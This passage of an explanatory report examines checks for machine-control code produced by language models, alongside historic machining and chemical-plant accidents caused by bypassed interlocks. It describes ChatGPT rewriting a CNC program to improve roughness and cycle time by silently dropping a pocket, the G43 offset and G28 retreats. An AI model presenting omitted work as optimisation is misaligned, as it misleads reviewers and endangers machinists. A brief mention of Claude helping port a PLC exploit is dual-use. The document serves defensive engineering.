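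The researchers gave ChatGPT this program and the part drawing. They asked it to rewrite the code to improve product quality and shorten the cycle time, but did not tell it to preserve the shape. They then cut three parts with each program, using the same machine, tools and clamping.

| | SolidCam's program | ChatGPT's version |
|---|---|---|
| Average roughness (Ra) | 0.68 µm | 0.11 µm |
| Cycle time | 2 min 39 s | 1 min 45 s |
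| Pocket | Milled | Missing |
| Tool length offset (`G43`) | Present | Missing until the researchers restored it |
| Return to a safe position (`G28`) | Present | Missing, needed manual correction |

The pocket operation had made up 31 percent of the code. The new parts also had four holes that did not belong. The researchers put back `G43`, the tool length offset command, before cutting anything, because without it the tool can crash into the part at full speed (see the calculation in the section on cutting paths).

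The paper gives the time saving as 37 percent, but going from 159 seconds to 105 saves 54 seconds, or 34 percent. Leaving out the pocket accounts for 45 of those seconds. The other operations went from 114 seconds to 105, so the real improvement was about 8 percent.

The smoother surface is also of limited use, because the drawing allows a roughness of up to 3.2 µm and the original parts were already almost five times smoother than that. The paper attributes the improvement to more aggressive cutting parameters, but also states that a low feed gives a better surface. At the top of the reported ranges, the feed rose from 2,000 to 3,000 mm per minute and the spindle speed from 6,000 to 7,500 revolutions per minute. If those figures apply to the same operation, the tool advanced 20 percent further per revolution, which would normally leave a rougher surface. With only three parts per program,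 a difference in cutter wear could explain some of the result.

The researchers suggest that ChatGPT dropped the pocket because its training favours short output, because it does not understand machining geometry, or because examples of "optimised" code are usually simplified code. One request about one part isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. The model dates from late 2024 or early 2025, and current models write much better G-code, as GPT-6 Astra's results in the MillBill comparison show. The experiment is therefore poor evidence of how often a model would make these mistakes today, but still a good test of which checks would catch them.

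### How to catch each omission

The researchers caught the length offset problem by reading the program. They also noticed that the pocket was missing, since the new list of operations did not include one. They cut the parts anyway because they wanted to measure them. A workshop that approved programs by roughness and cycle time would have accepted this one. An inspector measuring the finished part might also have passed it unless the inspection list included the pocket, because ChatGPT's parts were slightly closer to the nominal height and length on the features that both versions had.

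| Fault | Comparison with the original program | Check that needs no original |
|---|---|---|
| Missing pocket | One operation has no counterpart | Simulated stock has excess material where the pocket should be |
| Four extra holes | New drilling positions | Simulated stock has gouges |
| Missing `G43` | No length offset after tool changes | A script rejects Z moves with no offset active |
| Missing `G28` | No retreat at the end of an operation | A rule requires a retreat before each tool change |

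A line-by-line comparison would be hard to use because ChatGPT had changed speeds and feeds throughout the program. It is better to compare short summaries of each program that list, for each tool, what area it covers, how deep it goes, how fast it runs, and whether its length offset is active. Even a line count would have shown that almost a third of the program was missing.

The comparison can't distinguish a harmful deletion from a useful one, such as removing a pass that cuts only air, but a simulation of the remaining stock can. However, a simple simulator may treat every coordinate as the position of the tool's tip, whether or not `G43` is active. It would then show a perfect hole where the real machine would drive the spindle towards the table. A workshop therefore needs both the script and the simulation, and should run both again after someone repairs the program by hand. The program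 that cut the metal in Cluj-Napoca was ChatGPT's with human corrections, which could also have contained mistakes.

### A proven program with the wrong jaw pressure

A correct program can also kill someone. In June 1997, a Minnesota machinist was preparing a computer-controlled lathe to make aluminium discs about 17 inches across. He bolted a disc to a fixture and clamped the fixture in the lathe's hydraulic jaws. The job needed a jaw pressure of 300 pounds per square inch, but the manual control was still set to 170 from the previous job.

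According to the state investigation, CDC's *Machinist Dies After Being Struck By Object Thrown From Turning Lathe*, the lathe's jaws held the disc and fixture while the program cut the outer edge at about 500 revolutions per minute. The program then raised the speed to nearly 1,500 to bore the centre. Outward force grows with the square of the speed, so it became about nine times as large. The jaws lost their grip, and the disc and fixture, together weighing about 75 pounds, knocked the door off the lathe and hit the machinist in the head. He died two days later.

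The company had recently made nearly 1,000 identical parts. That is stronger evidence that a program works than any simulation, but it applied only to a lathe with the right jaw pressure. The program could not set the pressure or respond to it, and the setup screens did not prompt the operator to check it.

OSHA's *Employee Killed When Struck by Machinery Part*, the US workplace safety regulator's summary of the same accident, adds that the machinist was running the program one step at a time. This is the usual precaution for a new setup, but it failed because running one step safely didn't show whether the next would be safe. Everything was stable at 500 revolutions per minute, and the following step tripled the speed. The door's interlock could confirm only that the door was closed, not that it was strong enough to stop a flying disc.

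The investigators recommended that the lathe display a prompt for the jaw pressure during setup and not continue until the operator had set it. They thought this would probably have prevented the death. A pressure sensor would be safer still, because an operator in a hurry can confirm a setting without looking at the gauge.

A language model could create the same mismatch without anyone touching the jaws. If someone asks the model to shorten a lathe's cycle time and it raises the spindle speed by 25 percent, the outward force on the jaws rises by 56 percent, while the setup sheet still lists the old clamping pressure. The check has to compare the new speed with the highest speed at which that pressure can hold the part.

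### Speeds entered at the machine

In the Michigan accident, a machine operator typed the fatal command directly into the control panel, so it was not part of a program. A programmer had asked the operator, who was 23, to check whether a long drill ran true (spun without wobbling). The test speed was 300 revolutions per minute, but according to CDC's *Mill Hand Dies When Drill Was Thrown From Shattered Hardened Steel Tool*, he apparently entered 3,000. A speed override set to 110 percent raised this to 3,300.

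The drill was at the end of two extensions, one of which the company had made from soft steel. It was spinning at eleven times the intended speed, which multiplied the outward force from a small wobble by 121. The soft extension bent to a right angle, the other hit the tool changer and shattered, and the drill flew through the open doors into the operator's chest.

A program-file checker would have had nothing to examine. The only check was the operator reading the screen, where the wrong number remained visible. The machine was also too old to accept a speed limit. Even a machine-wide limit might not have helped, because the spindle could run at 5,000 revolutions per minute. The limit had to be set for that particular assembly of drill and extensions.

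A language model that calls machine functions directly uses a similar route. A function such as "run the spindle at this speed" must look up the tool in the spindle and refuse a speed above that tool's limit. It must also account for the override, which can raise a requested speed from just within the limit to above it.

A machine's overrides can behave in ways that can't be predicted from the program. OSHA's *Employee killed when struck by flying steel pipe elbow* describes a 1989 accident on a computer-controlled mill with a dial for adjusting the speed of its table. Turning the dial below its lowest setting, 50 percent, made the table speed up to its maximum. OSHA assumes that this is why a steel elbow weighing at least 1,500 pounds broke loose and killed the operator. A checker that assumed turning the dial down always slows the table would have been wrong below 50 percent.

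In a British case from 2012, a worker entered 3,520 revolutions per minute by mistake, and a workpiece and its clamp flew out of the lathe and bruised him. Manufacturing Management's *Dorset machining company fined after employee suffers bruising* reports that the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, found that someone had disabled the interlock on the guard.

### Staff who override the safeguards

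Investigators have repeatedly found disabled interlocks in machine shops. HSE prosecuted a company in 2023 after an accident on a machine with defeated interlocks. The U.S. Department of Labor cited a Wisconsin firm after a lathe operator died in 2016 on a machine running with its interlocks bypassed. A plant should therefore not relax its checks on generated code just because a machine is supposed to have a working interlock.

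The most detailed investigations of overrides come from chemical plants. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Sterigenics* (2006) covers a Californian plant that sterilised medical products with ethylene oxide, a toxic and explosive gas. A computer ran each cycle in a fixed order. It filled a chamber with the gas, pumped most of it out, and washed the chamber repeatedly with nitrogen or air to remove the rest. An operator waited until the washing was finished, then opened the door a few inches, which sent the remaining traces to a burner with an open flame.

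On 19 August 2004, technicians were finishing a test cycle with 125 pounds of gas and no products in the chamber. They believed the washes only removed gas that products had absorbed, so they asked to skip them. The maintenance supervisor agreed and gave a technician the password for changing the sequence. The first evacuation removes only 55 to 60 percent of the gas, so at least 50 pounds remained. When the technician opened the door, the gas reached the flame, and the fire travelled back through the ducts and blew up the chamber. Flying glass injured four people, and the accident disrupted operations for nine months.

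The password was meant to ensure that someone responsible assessed every change. The supervisor assessed this one but had the same misunderstanding as the technicians, much as the properties for the gripper program contained the same misreading as its code. Investigators interviewed ten employees about this, and only managers and senior engineers knew what the washes were for. No instrument measured the gas in the chamber, so there was no independent check on the supervisor's judgment.

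The backup was also inadequate. The ventilation mixed each part of air from the chamber with four parts of air from elsewhere. Investigators estimated the concentration in the chamber at 180,000 parts per million, which the ventilation would have diluted to 36,000, still above the explosive limit of 26,000. The engineers had chosen the dilution assuming that the washes always ran.

An earlier hazard analysis, from 1993, made the same assumption. It listed a door opening with gas inside and gave the consequence as "no effect", because the computer would prevent it. Proofs and simulations of a PLC program have the same weakness if technicians can skip a step or force an output at run time. Someone should check those manual commands as well, or the controller should refuse them in states that nobody has checked.

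Operators at the Bayer CropScience plant in West Virginia had to fill a vessel with clean solvent and heat it before adding pesticide residue, because concentrated residue can react violently. During a hurried restart on 28 August 2008, they forgot the solvent. An interlock should have kept the residue out of the cold vessel, but staff had bypassed it. The reaction ran out of control and the vessel exploded, killing two workers and injuring eight, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Issues Report on 2008 Bayer CropScience Explosion* (2011).

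Slides from the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2009) list a second bypassed interlock, for minimum flow, and a feed valve in manual mode. Staff had bypassed the temperature interlock in earlier operations with managers' knowledge. The board's *In House Testimony CSB Chairman John Bresland Cites Significant Lapses* traces the habit to an undersized heater, which made it hard to reach the temperature that the interlock required.

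The interlock had regularly obstructed ordinary work, so staff had learned to ignore it before the one time it was needed. A code checker that often rejects good programs, as SemaPLC's gate did, encourages people to ignore it too. A plant should count how often people override its checks and fix the cause, as Bayer could have done by installing a larger heater.

### No reported accidents from generated control code

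There appears to be no reliable public report of a control program written by a language model accidentally damaging equipment or injuring someone. The nearest case is a security test in which Forescout researchers used Anthropic's Claude to adapt an attack from one WAGO PLC model to another. Kovacs (2026), in *Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars*, reports that the process left the device unusable. This was attack code rather than a faulty control program, and the researchers had to guide Claude considerably. Still, the test shows that code written by a language model can disable a controller without going through any of the checks on the controller's ordinary program.

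In August 2026, US agencies warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens PLCs (Infosecurity Magazine, *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs*, 2026). The warning is about deliberate intrusion, so it doesn't show how often generated control programs fail by accident.

Incident databases are not yet much help in finding such failures. The OECD runs a monitor that collects press reports about AI and summarises them automatically. Its entry on the Siemens warning, OECD's *AI-Generated Exploits Used in Ongoing Attacks on U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2026), describes equipment damage as a risk but justifies its classification by stating that harm has already occurred. Another entry, OECD's *AI-Generated Code Causes Production Failure and Employee Firing at Indian Startup* (2026), concerns a software company, where "production" means the live version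 of a program, although the title could suggest a factory accident. Anyone who counted incidents by their labels would misclassify both entries.

The lack of reports is weak evidence that generated code is safe. A broken cutter or damaged spindle normally leads to a repair bill but no public record. US employers have to notify OSHA of deaths and certain serious injuries, but not of a machine crash that hurts nobody. A machinist who notices a missing `G43` and adds it has even less reason to tell anyone, and the omission in Cluj-Napoca is public only because the people who found it were writing a paper.

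When an accident does reach an official database, the entry may not show who or what wrote the code. OSHA's two summaries have fields for the victim's age, sex, injury and occupation, but none for where the program came from. Investigators would have to ask whether a language model wrote it, and the employer might not know.

Databases can also miss a known hazard. While investigating Sterigenics, the Chemical Safety Board searched the main databases for explosions involving similar burners and found very few reported injuries or deaths, but professional papers described numerous incidents, many with serious property damage. The sterilisation industry alone had about ten such explosions between 1994 and 1998.

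Investigations are also slow. The Michigan report appeared almost a year after the accident, the Sterigenics report after 19 months and the Bayer report after 29. Siemens' Eigen agent dates only from April 2026, so a detailed official report by December on an accident involving its code would be unusually quick.

No one publishes how many generated programs have run on real machines. If 1,000 independent runs produced no accidents, and every accident would have been reported, the true accident rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. If only one accident in ten becomes public, that upper limit rises to about 3 percent, which would be too high for a factory that starts a new program every day.

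Better records would require little new technology. An accident report could list the software that wrote the program, the hash of the version that ran, the checks it had passed, and any later edits or overrides. The EU machinery regulation's five-year log will preserve some of this, but only for safety software, which excludes most generated G-code and ordinary PLC programs.
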